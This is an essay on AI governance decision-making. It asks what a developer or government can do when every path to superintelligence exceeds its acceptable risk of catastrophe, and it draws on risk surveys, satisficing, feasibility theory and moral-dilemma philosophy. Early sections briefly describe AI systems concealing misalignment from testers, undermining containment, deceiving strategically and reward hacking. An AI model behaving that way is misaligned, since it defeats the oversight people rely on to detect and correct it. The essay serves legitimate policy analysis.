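# Creating New Options When Every Path for AI Development Looks Too Dangerous

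## The situation: every available path carries too much risk

AI governance is the study of how companies, governments and international bodies can steer the development of artificial intelligence. One of its hardest problems arises when a decision-maker estimates the chance that each possible course of AI development ends in catastrophe and finds every one too dangerous to accept. The usual advice is to pick the safest course, but the decision-maker has already judged that one unacceptable too. Some researchers think people should instead create new options, for instance by negotiating a slowdown or building tools that would let rivals check on each other.

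### The technology and the danger

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build them. These developers train very large neural networks on vast amounts of data and increasingly release them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training shapes a system's behaviour, rather than a programmer writing it line by line, so developers learn how the system behaves by testing it. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and conduct match what people intend.

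Failed alignment matters most when it leads to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses that term for cases in which advanced AI operates outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. An AI system might undermine the measures meant to contain it, or people might passively give up control by delegating one decision after another.

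*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI that far surpasses humanity in every activity of strategic importance. The route to it that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Once AI systems do an AI company's research, each generation speeds up the development of the next, and years of progress could happen in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In a podcast interview recorded in July 2026 (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*), he gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research.

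Kokotajlo thinks speed is dangerous because failures can be hidden. Engineers normally make a machine safe by watching it go wrong and fixing it. But a capable misaligned system that understood its situation could conceal its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so ordinary testing would not reveal it. Developers need time to find such faults by other means, and to restart training when they find one. Kokotajlo expects them to have to stop for this several times on the way to superintelligence, and a race leaves little time to do so.

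### Why some researchers see no safe path

According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo believes that none of the default paths through superintelligence is safe. In the interview, he describes the choices a US president might face in 2028 or 2029. Under "Plan D", for default or do nothing, American companies race each other and China as fast as they can. "Plan C" adds safety rules but keeps them light enough to preserve the American lead, which in practice limits the delay to a few months. "Plan B" adds efforts to degrade Chinese AI, possibly by sabotage, which risks escalation. The remaining choices, a shutdown or the slowdown that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, need a deal with China. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues.

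Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, came to a similar position in May 2025. They rated four scenarios against four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war, and lasting rule by a bad regime. Continued light regulation rated high on loss of control and misuse. A race led by the US government rated high on everything except misuse. A standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects rated high on war and moderate on loss of control. They judged the risk unacceptable in every scenario except an internationally coordinated halt, and they recommend building the technical and legal systems needed for one, which do not yet exist.

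These ratings are two people's judgements, with no probabilities attached. Both groups already regarded AI as a grave danger before they compared any plans. Wider surveys better indicate how far others share that view.

### What experts estimate, and why they disagree

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if progress is rapid enough that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

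Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher numbers for the same period in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting participants see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimated probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Of the 24 kinds of risk, 18 reached at least 10% under business as usual, and none fell below 5% even with the extra effort.

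Most of the gap between 1% and 21.5% probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues counted any event with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could meet that definition without threatening humanity. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, which shows how much the definition matters. The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be added up to get a total, because the risks overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability.

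Individuals' public estimates of the risk vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many of these people gave no time period, and some meant extinction while others meant permanent disempowerment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's range as the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization, which is broader than either of those outcomes.

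Risk estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a talk at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the event, gave a mean of 50.5%, but people who attend a talk on AI risk are not a random sample. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who know least about AI safety concepts also worry least. Ignorance may make people complacent, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study the subject.

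Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports some critics' complaint that speculation about doom draws attention from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Direct evidence does not settle how serious the risk of doom is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found emerging support for strategic deception and for reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its success, but the evidence on other relevant traits remains contested. The review rated loss of control only weakly plausible on present evidence, but it attributed that rating to immature testing methods and did not imply that the risk is low.

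So the numbers are informed opinions, and few of them are estimates of how likely catastrophe is *on each path*, which is what a decision-maker needs to know. The two large surveys come closest, since one separates slow progress from rapid progress and the other separates business as usual from extra effort. In both, the estimate depends heavily on what people do.

### A limit on risk, and what happens when nothing meets it

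A limit is the highest probability of catastrophe that a decision-maker will tolerate. Regulators of dangerous industries use such limits, and Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A usable limit must specify the event and the period as well as the percentage, for the same reasons that the surveys are hard to compare.

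Some people judge the risk to be higher than they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* draws on a survey of 111 national security professionals, taken between April and July 2026, which defined catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. Among respondents who gave both an estimate of the risk and a level they could accept, 61% gave an estimate at or above that level. This figure includes anyone whose estimate only equalled their limit. The limit also applied to one particular course. The Institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes it as the risk respondents would accept for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI, so the survey doesn't show whether they would accept some other course.

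The rule that goes with a limit has two steps. First strike out every path whose probability of catastrophe is above the limit. Then choose the best of what remains, by whatever else matters. If *A* is the set of available paths, *p(a)* the probability of catastrophe on path *a*, and *L* the limit, the acceptable paths are

*F* = { *a* in *A* : *p(a)* ≤ *L* }.

The rule has no solution when *F* is empty, even though nobody has made a mistake. The decision-maker must then give up at least one of three assumptions: that the choice must come from *A*, that the probabilities are right, or that nothing above *L* is acceptable.

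To maximise expected value, by contrast, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each path, and takes the path with the highest total. Any finite list of paths has a highest total, so this method always yields a choice, even if every path is grim. It also lets large enough benefits outweigh a high risk, which a limit on risk does not allow. The limit rule is related to what decision theorists call satisficing.

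### An illustrative case

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the difference. In this example, one frontier developer is more careful than its rivals and slightly ahead of them. Each percentage is the chance that anyone's AI causes a catastrophe, and the limit is 5%.

| Path | What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone races | All developers, the careful one included, go as fast as they can | 20% |
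| The careful developer stays in and spends its lead on safety | Rivals race; the careful developer uses its head start for safety work | 15% |
| The careful developer stops alone | Rivals race without it | 21% |

Lone restraint, in which one developer slows down or stops while its rivals do not, is the worst option because frontier development continues without the developer most likely to notice a problem.

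Every path fails the 5% test, including both ways of doing nothing. If the careful developer changes nothing and keeps racing, the risk is 20%. If it closes its laboratory, the risk is 21%. Its position differs from that of a patient who may face less danger by declining a risky operation.

Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 units and a catastrophe −1,000. The expected value of racing is then 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 1,000 = −120, compared with −65 for staying in carefully and −131 for stopping alone, so someone maximising expected value would stay in carefully. If racing brought twice the benefits when it went well, its expected value would rise to −40, and the same person would race despite a chance of catastrophe five percentage points higher. Someone who would accept at most a 5% chance of catastrophe would refuse both to race and to stay in carefully.

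### Four ways to respond

The careful developer could raise its risk limit from 5% to 15%, which would make staying in the race acceptable. Sometimes this is honest, because the developer may have picked 5% before learning what the alternatives were. But if it raises the limit whenever the limit gets in the way, the limit no longer constrains it, and rivals and regulators will notice. Lowering its risk estimates without new evidence until a path falls under the limit does the same thing less openly.

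The developer could also keep the limit and take the path that exceeds it least. It would act the same way, staying in the race at 15%, but would still say that 15% is too much. The limit would no longer rule out paths that exceed it. In practice, once a company has a least bad plan and its staff and investors are committed to it, the company can also easily stop looking for anything better.

A developer that refuses to take part contributes nothing to a project it considers intolerable, and some people think that settles the question whatever the consequences. In this example, refusing raises the risk by six percentage points compared with staying in carefully, and the developer loses whatever influence it had over its rivals. The answer depends on the figures. If the careful developer's presence were speeding up the race, stopping alone might be the safest of the three options.

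The remaining response is to create a path that is not yet on the list, such as a slowdown that also binds rivals. This keeps both the limit and the estimates and changes *A* instead. It takes money and political effort, perhaps gives up some of the developer's lead, and may fail. Even if it succeeds, the new path may still be too risky. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under the negotiated slowdown he favours, which would not pass a 5% test. The new path also protects nobody until someone can take it, and in the meantime the careful developer is still on one of the three paths in the table.

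## The argument for creating a new option

Someone who wants to create a new path for AI development, instead of taking the least bad of the existing ones, relies on an argument with four premises:

1. If a path is riskier than the limit, people should not take it when they could have an acceptable one instead.
2. Every path on the present list is riskier than the limit.
3. The list is incomplete, because it reflects who drew it up and circumstances that people can change.
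4. At least one missing path would fall within the limit, and people could bring it about in time and at a bearable cost.

If all four premises are true, people should work to create that path. Critics usually dispute the fourth, because most of the proposed paths require coordination between rivals, who may refuse. The first three premises are also not obvious.

### Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives

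The first premise rules out a path that exceeds the limit only when a better one is available. If there is none, people may still take that path, just as a driver might cross a flooded bridge to reach a hospital when no other road is open.

In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. Each option comes with some risk, along with its costs and benefits. A commuter who drives to work puts up with a small chance of a crash because walking would take all morning. If a fast, cheap train line opened, the drive might no longer be worth the danger, even though the road would be as dangerous as before. Similarly, a 15% chance of catastrophe might be tolerable if every other option were worse, but intolerable once an option with a 4% chance became available.

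This supports the first premise, but it also makes a fixed limit look odd. If what people should accept always depends on their alternatives, a developer can't settle on 5% before it knows its options. It can still use 5% as a signal to look for a better option.

There is also a difficulty with the words "could have", since nobody can be sure of getting a better path. Take the invented figures from the earlier example, in which the careful developer's least bad choice is to stay in the race at a 15% risk. Suppose an attempt to create a 4% path has a one-in-five chance of success, that the developer stays in the race if the attempt fails, and that trying does not itself change the risk. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

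0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.8%.

That is better than 15% but still far above 5%. The attempt would need about a 91% chance of success to bring the overall risk down to 5%. So someone who applied the limit strictly to every course of action would have to reject this attempt and every other option. The argument works only for people who care how far they are above the limit as well as whether they are above it.

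Most people do care about that. Someone who maximises expected value and has no limit would also favour the attempt, as long as the reduction in risk outweighed the downsides. The case for creating options therefore doesn't rest entirely on the limit, which is mainly useful for deciding when to start looking and when to stop.

### Whether every path exceeds the limit

Whether the second premise holds depends on whose estimates one uses and what period they cover. For example, assuming rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median estimate is within a 5% limit for the period to 2030 but exceeds it for that to 2100.

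People can also make the premise true too easily by setting a very low limit. A limit of one in a million would rule out nearly any course of advanced AI development, and nobody could create a path that met it. Searching for new options only makes sense if the limit is low enough to exclude the present paths but high enough that some achievable path might meet it.

The estimates may also be too vague to compare with any limit. In a footnote to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon describes giving students and friends a problem of this kind. The payoff depended heavily on a very uncertain event, and one of the alternatives could bring either a large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probability of each. The people he asked were extremely reluctant to stick to the alternatives he had given them and tried to invent new ones that depended less on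 the uncertain event.

Simon called this "crude empiricism" and gave no numbers, so it is only an anecdote. Still, his friends had a reason to want a new option, and it didn't require them to estimate anything. In AI, the uncertain event might be whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. A race goes well only if alignment is easy. A slowdown gives people time to cope if it is hard and causes some delay if it is easy. Someone who has no idea which is true, and so can't say whether racing carries a 3% or a 40% risk, may reasonably prefer the path whose outcome depends less on the answer.

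### Two ways for an option to be missing

Standard theories of rational choice explain how to pick the best of a set of alternatives. Simon pointed out that these theories treat the set as a fixed constraint, which the chooser does not reason about. He thought real people rarely have the knowledge or computing power to choose this way, and he proposed a simpler model.

In his model, *A* is the set of everything the chooser could do, and the chooser considers only a smaller set of alternatives within it. The chooser looks for an alternative that is good enough rather than the best one. The standard for "good enough" is the aspiration level. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. This saves a great deal of calculation, but there may be no alternative that is good enough. If none of those considered is, the chooser may search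 the rest of *A* for more.

A limit on risk is a kind of aspiration level, and the three paths in the earlier example's table are the careful developer's considered set. So Simon's model fits the first part of the argument well. When no option in the set is good enough, the natural next step is to add more options.

But the search that Simon describes finds alternatives that were already open to the chooser, and many of the proposed paths for AI are not yet open. A company cannot bring about a verified international slowdown by thinking harder about its own choices, because other people have to agree to it. An option can be missing because nobody has thought of it or because nobody can take it yet, and showing each requires different evidence.

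In *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty*, the philosopher Hansson (1996) calls the general problem "uncertainty of demarcation", meaning that it is not clear what the options are. In one form of it, the list of options is unfinished. For example, a government might bury its nuclear waste permanently and learn a year later of a much safer method.

Hansson sees three ways to handle an unfinished list of options. The government could pick the best method it knows and close the matter. It could store the waste temporarily while researchers look for something better. Or it could bury the waste in a way that lets people dig it up again, and continue the research. Closing the matter is harder to justify if every known method has serious drawbacks, and waiting is harder to justify if the problem gets worse with time. Pessimists think both conditions hold for AI, which would favour the third approach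 of acting now in a way that people can later undo. However, a race to superintelligence is extremely hard to undo.

### Evidence that people overlook options

Psychologists have tested how well people list their own options. Gettys, in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, describes a three-year programme at the University of Oklahoma on what people do before they make a choice. In this line of research, college students read about a realistic problem and listed actions that might solve it. According to *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, another report from the same group, the students rarely came up with all the actions worth considering, and several studies replicated the result.

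Laziness doesn't seem to be the explanation. In a 1982 study, Pliske, Gettys, Manning and Casey offered participants substantial money for good performance, but this improved neither the number nor the quality of the actions they proposed. Much of the evidence comes from one laboratory, since the same four people also wrote *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987), but Pitz, Sachs and Heerboth had reported similar failures in 1980.

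It is not clear how far this applies to governments and companies. A student working alone has no advisers or critics, while a government can ask hundreds of officials and outside experts for ideas, and their combined list will usually be longer than any one person's. To show that a student has missed an action, researchers need a fuller list to compare with, so somebody else must have thought of that action.

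The management researcher Paul Nutt studied hundreds of decisions in organisations and found that managers often seized on one idea early and looked no further. Staff may also avoid suggesting anything that would lose their employer money or status. If an employee at a frontier developer proposes giving up part of the company's lead, colleagues and investors will probably dislike the idea, so it may never reach the list of options.

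Even so, the experiments support the third premise less than they first appear to. Researchers have already published detailed proposals for slowdowns, verification schemes and defensive technologies. The careful developer leaves a coordinated slowdown off its list of options because it cannot choose one, and better brainstorming would not change that. The experiments make it likely that some useful variants of these proposals are still missing, but they don't show whether anyone can turn a known proposal into something that a company or government could choose.

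### Designing options from what people want

To produce better options, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1996) advises people to write down their values first and then design alternatives to serve them. He thinks people usually start with a list of alternatives, which is a mistake because alternatives matter only as means of getting what people value. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) applies the same idea, using objectives to prompt new alternatives.

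The careful developer wants neither to race nor to stop for its own sake. It probably wants enough time to find hidden faults in its systems, assurance that a less careful rival will not overtake it in the meantime, and a world that can survive some mistakes. Starting from these aims gives it a different list of options. The wish for time suggests a slowdown, and the worry about rivals suggests that the slowdown must bind them too and that everyone needs a way to check compliance. The last aim suggests defensive technology, which might help even if no rival agrees to anything.

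Groups can use the method too. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney cites his work with Tim McDaniels on strategic decisions at BC Hydro, a Canadian electricity company, and a paper with Robin Gregory on using stakeholders' values to create policy alternatives. Rival states are a harder case because each may value staying ahead of the other. If that is what they care about most, listing their values will expose the conflict without suggesting a way around it. But a state that wants a lead only for protection might accept another form of protection.

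Working backwards from values can also make a wish look like a plan. Describing "a slowdown that binds everyone and that everyone can verify" does not make it possible. The second half of the third premise is still hard to deny, because new technology, laws and incentives do change what people can choose. But they can also remove options. For instance, if cheaper training methods let small groups build dangerous systems, a slowdown that would have worked with a few large companies may no longer work.

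### Moral dilemmas as a reason to change the situation

The argument also has a moral version, drawn from philosophers' work on moral dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes these as cases in which someone ought to do each of two things and can do either, but cannot do both. Greenspan (1983) uses the example of a doctor who ought to save each of two patients who need him equally, but doesn't have time to save both.

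Greenspan was responding to Ruth Barcan Marcus, who argued in 1980 that such dilemmas are real but do not show that the moral rules are inconsistent. By her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The doctor's duties are consistent because they would not conflict in a world where the hospital employed a second doctor. Marcus also concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions to face fewer of these conflicts. Although the doctor can do little during the emergency, the hospital can hire a second doctor before the next one.

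A decision-maker whose limit excludes every path is in a similar position. The encyclopedia calls a situation in which every feasible action is forbidden a "prohibition dilemma". On Marcus's view, facing such a dilemma does not show that the rule is flawed. Someone with a 5% limit could say that the limit is sensible, that people could obey it in a world where rivals were able to slow down together, and that they should therefore try to make this world more like that one.

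The encyclopedia replies that this is little comfort to someone who has to act now. Defence lawyers must keep their clients' secrets but must also be candid with the court, which includes reporting perjury. These duties would never conflict if clients never lied, but that doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied. A developer that must decide this month whether to train a dangerous system would be in a similar position.

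Timing matters even more for AI than for the hospital. The hospital learns from one emergency and prepares for the next. After a large enough AI catastrophe, people may not get another chance, so they would have to change the situation before they are first forced to choose.

Many philosophers deny that there are any true dilemmas. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. These philosophers would say her duty is to save one child or the other, since that is the best she can do. By the same reasoning, a developer that takes a 15% path does nothing wrong if it truly has no better choice.

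That conclusion still allows for a duty to look for a better choice first. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher John Holbo holds that the principles that exclude dilemmas are true only in ideal worlds. In the real world, he holds, they serve to make people look for permissible options, although there may be none. *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal* (Cholbi, 2016) treats the denial of dilemmas as an assumption that should guide moral thinking whether or not anyone can prove it. Someone who assumes that an acceptable choice exists will probably search longer than someone who has decided that every choice is wrong.

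Some developers also helped start the race that they now consider too dangerous. Thomas Hill, another philosopher quoted in the encyclopedia who denies that genuine moral dilemmas exist, thinks morality requires people to decide conscientiously from their current situation, even if their own wrongdoing put them there. A developer that accepts Hill's view can't use the fact that the race has already begun as an excuse to keep racing.

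Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes two questions that a person in this position might ask. The "obvious question" is what to do. The "tragic question" is whether any of the alternatives is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question, but Nussbaum thinks it often makes that question look like the only one that matters. She thinks people should face the tragic question because doing so helps them work out how to design a society in which tragic choices are rarer.

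Her best-known example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrifices his daughter so that his army can sail to Troy. In an interview with Bill Moyers titled *Martha Nussbaum*, she says that Agamemnon pretty clearly has to do it, but that he has no right to conclude that all is well because he chose correctly. Likewise, a developer that takes the 15% path can still call it unacceptable without contradicting itself, which gives it a reason to try to change the situation.

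The comparison with Agamemnon is inexact because he kills one person for certain, whereas the developer exposes everyone to a chance of harm. People impose small risks on each other all the time without doing wrong. But a 15% chance of catastrophe is not small, and most of the people exposed to it never agreed to it, so it seems fair to ask the tragic question. Someone who expects AI to bring those people enormous benefits might still answer that taking the risk would not wrong them.

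### Whether to raise the limit instead

Simon's model also contains a second, opposite response to failure. When people find it hard to discover a satisfactory alternative, he suggests, their aspiration level falls until something they had already considered becomes good enough. A house seller who gets no offers of $15,000 may eventually decide that $13,000 is fine. The equivalent for AI is to conclude that a 5% limit was too strict.

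Simon's model doesn't treat adjusting the standard as a worse response than widening the search. He says that some choosers mostly search and others mostly adjust the standard, and he calls the first kind more persistent. People could work out how persistent it is rational to be if they could measure the payoffs and the cost of searching on the same scale, but he thought they usually can't. So an advocate of new options can't simply appeal to Simon's model, because it describes giving up just as well as continuing to search.

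However, a calculation in Simon's appendix helps to decide between them. A seller must choose a minimum price each day and knows how likely each offer is. The best minimum for today equals the price the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offers and setting the best minimum on every later day.

Suppose, to take some invented numbers, that the seller has three days left and gets one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the seller must take whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average. On the second day, then, the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. With that minimum, the seller who reaches the second day can expect

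(15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $16,000,

because a $12,000 offer leads to a refusal and an average of $15,000 the next day. So on the first day the minimum should be $16,000. The standard falls as the deadline approaches and there are fewer chances left to do better.

The careful developer could set its limit in the same way. With the earlier figures, an attempt to create a 4% path leaves an expected risk of 12.8%. By Simon's reasoning, the developer should accept any path with a risk of 12.8% or less. That is much looser than its original 5%, so the critics are right that the limit should rise. But the least bad path on its list carries a risk of 15%, so the developer should still carry on trying to create something better.

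The limit would rise all the way to 15% only if the attempt had no chance of success or meant giving up more than it was worth. So someone who wants to raise the limit that far because nothing better is available rejects the fourth premise, that people could create an acceptable path in time and without giving up too much. This is a disagreement about what is feasible, which Simon's model can't settle.

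The house sale differs from AI development in three ways. The house will still be there if the seller waits, but rivals keep building AI systems while a developer waits. The seller also knows how likely each offer is, and nobody has comparable figures for international agreements. Finally, a seller who settles for too little loses only their own money, whereas a developer that raises its limit makes that choice for everyone its systems might harm. Rivals may respond by raising their own limits. If each company decides that 15% is tolerable because the others are racing, their decisions help sustain the race that made 15% the best available option.

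The benefits of advanced AI could also justify a higher limit on risk, whether or not the search for a safer path succeeds. If advanced AI would cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, people would die because of a delay. Someone who learned how large the benefits were might reasonably accept a 10% risk of catastrophe, even if a path with a 4% risk existed but would arrive decades later. By contrast, the lack of a better option is a reason to raise the limit only for someone who has seriously tried to create one.

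## What counts as an option, and whose option it is

To judge whether people could create a safer path in time, we need to know who would have to act and what each of them could do. Proposals for such a path often begin with a phrase like "the world should slow down", but the world doesn't make decisions as a single actor, and no one company or government can slow everyone down just by deciding to.

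### Options and outcomes

An option is something a particular agent can bring about by deciding to, within the time available, whereas an outcome is a state of the world that may depend on many agents' decisions. A treaty limiting AI development is an outcome. It isn't an option for a company, which cannot sign treaties, or for one government, which needs another to sign too. But a company does have the option to propose a treaty, pay for research into verification (ways of checking that others keep an agreement), or offer to slow down if its rivals do, because it needs nobody's consent for any of these.

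In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith (2012) develops a similar definition from the common idea that an outcome is feasible if someone can bring it about. She first asks who that someone is. Suppose the grapes in a vineyard will soon rot. One person cannot pick them all, but a fruit-pickers' union can. The union counts as an agent because it has a way of making decisions and coordinating its members, which a crowd of unconnected people lacks even if it includes enough pickers. The definition also needs a time limit, since picking the grapes after they have rotted is no use. She concludes that an outcome is feasible if, within the relevant period, some agent has an available action with at least some chance of bringing it about.

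What is feasible depends on who is acting. In one of Lawford-Smith's examples, Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans emigrate, but Australia would struggle to take them in, because Kim would first have to let them go. Similarly, China's government could decide to restrict Chinese AI developers, whereas an American company can only try to influence that decision.

Lawford-Smith counts other people's motives among the constraints on an agent, but not the agent's own. Kim can't call opening the border infeasible for him just because he doesn't want to open it. A developer can truthfully say that it can't make its rivals slow down, but if it says that it can't slow down either, it probably means that it would lose too much by doing so.

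### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes agents cannot rely even on their own future decisions. Philosophers discuss this problem using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), someone asks the professor to review a graduate student's paper before an important job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write it, but she would not do so if she agreed. The question is whether she should agree.

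Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists think she should decline, because agreeing would in fact lead to the worst result. Actualists object that possibilists would have her agree no matter how terrible the consequences of her delay. Possibilists reply that under actualism, her own unreliability becomes an excuse for not helping.

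Jackson and Pargetter think the answer depends on which options one compares. She ought to say no if the choice is only between yes and no, but she ought to say yes and then write the review if the choice is between whole courses of action. These verdicts seem contradictory because she can't act on both. But in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter point out that she can still do everything she ought to. If she said yes and wrote the review, she would no longer have a reason to say no, since that reason was that she wouldn't write it.

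Another view, securitism, counts only what an agent can secure now. On this view, "agree and write" is one of Procrastinate's options today if, and only if, some decision she could make today would lead her to write the review. Douglas Portmore, who defends a form of securitism, allows for long projects whose details the agent doesn't know yet. A new doctoral student cannot yet plan to write about an idea she has never studied, but earning a doctorate may still be an option if deciding now to earn one would lead her to finish.

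Developers can face the same problem. Suppose a company plans to train a powerful system and to stop if safety tests go badly. Its rivals may be close behind and its investors impatient when the results arrive. If the company would then carry on regardless, "train, and stop if necessary" is not an option it can secure today. It should instead compare not training at all with training and carrying on even if the tests go badly. It might be able to create the option to train and stop if necessary by giving an outside body the power to halt the project, so that stopping no longer depends on the company's resolve under pressure.

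### When other people will not cooperate

Woodard, in *What's wrong with possibilism*, describes a case with the same structure but two people. Smith chooses first, and then Jones does. The best outcome requires both to do their part. Jones could do his part but would not, and if Smith does his anyway, the result will be worse than if Smith had done nothing. Even possibilists think Smith should base his choice on what Jones would actually do, because Jones is a different person. Rule consequentialists, who think people should follow whichever rules would be best for everyone to follow, may think Smith should do his part regardless. But Woodard notes that the leading versions of their theory make exceptions to prevent disasters.

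The careful developer in the earlier example is in Smith's position. Stopping would be its part in a joint slowdown, but stopping alone while its rivals keep racing is the most dangerous of its three paths.

Developers would succeed in stopping if they all tried, but this doesn't show that they have the option as a group, as Stemplowska (2016) explains in *Feasibility*. For one person, asking what would happen if she tried often gives the right answer. A lecturer who would never dance like a chicken in front of her students is still able to, because she would succeed if she tried. For groups, the same question gives odd results. Nobody has a way to get everyone on Earth to try to touch their own nose next Tuesday, but because nearly all of them would succeed if they tried, this would count as more feasible than a football team's plan for scoring a goal.

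Stemplowska also imagines two people in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons. They can save a life by pressing the same number, but they cannot communicate. They might succeed by luck, but she doesn't think saving the life is feasible for them, because neither knows which button to press. On her account, a group can feasibly do something only if its members can know what their parts are and some incentive would lead them to do those parts.

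Frontier developers are better placed than the people with the buttons because there are few of them and they can talk to each other, although antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. But talking is not enough without a shared plan for who slows down, by how much, and how the others will check. Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that when only an organised group could do something good and no such group exists, individuals can have a duty to take steps towards forming one. For a developer, that could mean drafting a plan and inviting its rivals to discuss it.

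### Feasible or not, and how feasible

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, propose two tests. One gives a yes-or-no answer, and an outcome fails it if a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, rules it out. The other compares how likely agents are to succeed if they try, given soft constraints such as economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives. Lawford-Smith's later paper expresses both as probabilities. If *O* is the outcome and *A* an action available to some agent, then *O* is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if

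P(*O* | *A*) > 0 for at least one *A*.

Its degree of feasibility is P(*O* | *A*\*), where *A*\* is the action that gives *O* the best chance.

The yes-or-no test excludes very little. No law of nature prevents the United States and China from slowing down AI together, so a slowdown would pass even if its chance of happening were one in a million. Stemplowska prefers a stricter standard and assumes, for the sake of argument, that an action must have at least a 50% chance of success to count as feasible. Otherwise it would be feasible for someone with no medical training to perform heart surgery. This threshold fits ordinary speech but would be a poor rule for AI. In the earlier example, an attempt with a one-in-five chance of success still reduced the overall risk from 15% to 12.8%. Estimating the chance of success is more useful than arguing about whether it is high enough to count as feasible.

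How much effort an option takes is separate from how likely it is to succeed. Lawford-Smith imagines a man who could stage his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage. Staging it would take all his time and money, but he could do it. Putting all one's money on black at a casino takes no effort, yet the chance of doubling it is slightly below half. Similarly, giving up a two-month lead over rivals would be painful for a developer but entirely within its power. Publishing an appeal for international cooperation is easy but may achieve nothing.

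What is feasible also changes over time. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) restates Lawford-Smith's example of someone who knows no Portuguese. She cannot speak it fluently today, but she can start studying and may be able to later. Some hard constraints are similarly temporary. If no one has a reliable method for checking some part of an agreement, research may produce one.

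That research takes resources away from other goals. Hamlin's *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017) gives the example of a disease that nobody can eradicate until someone discovers a vaccine. Money spent looking for the vaccine can't go to other good causes, so two goals that are each feasible may not be feasible together. Similarly, a developer with a two-month lead could use it for safety work or offer to give it up in return for a deal, but it can't use the same two months for both.

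### Four questions to ask of any new path

The definition of an option and the idea of degrees of feasibility lead to four questions about any proposed path:

1. **Who can act?** The answer should name a person or an organisation that can make decisions, such as a company's board or a government. "Humanity" and "the AI industry" don't qualify.
2. **By which steps?** Each step should be something that the agent, or someone it might persuade, can actually do.
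3. **By when?** A step that works only after the dangerous system exists is too late.
4. **With what chance of success?** This is the chance that the steps lead to the path if the agent tries.

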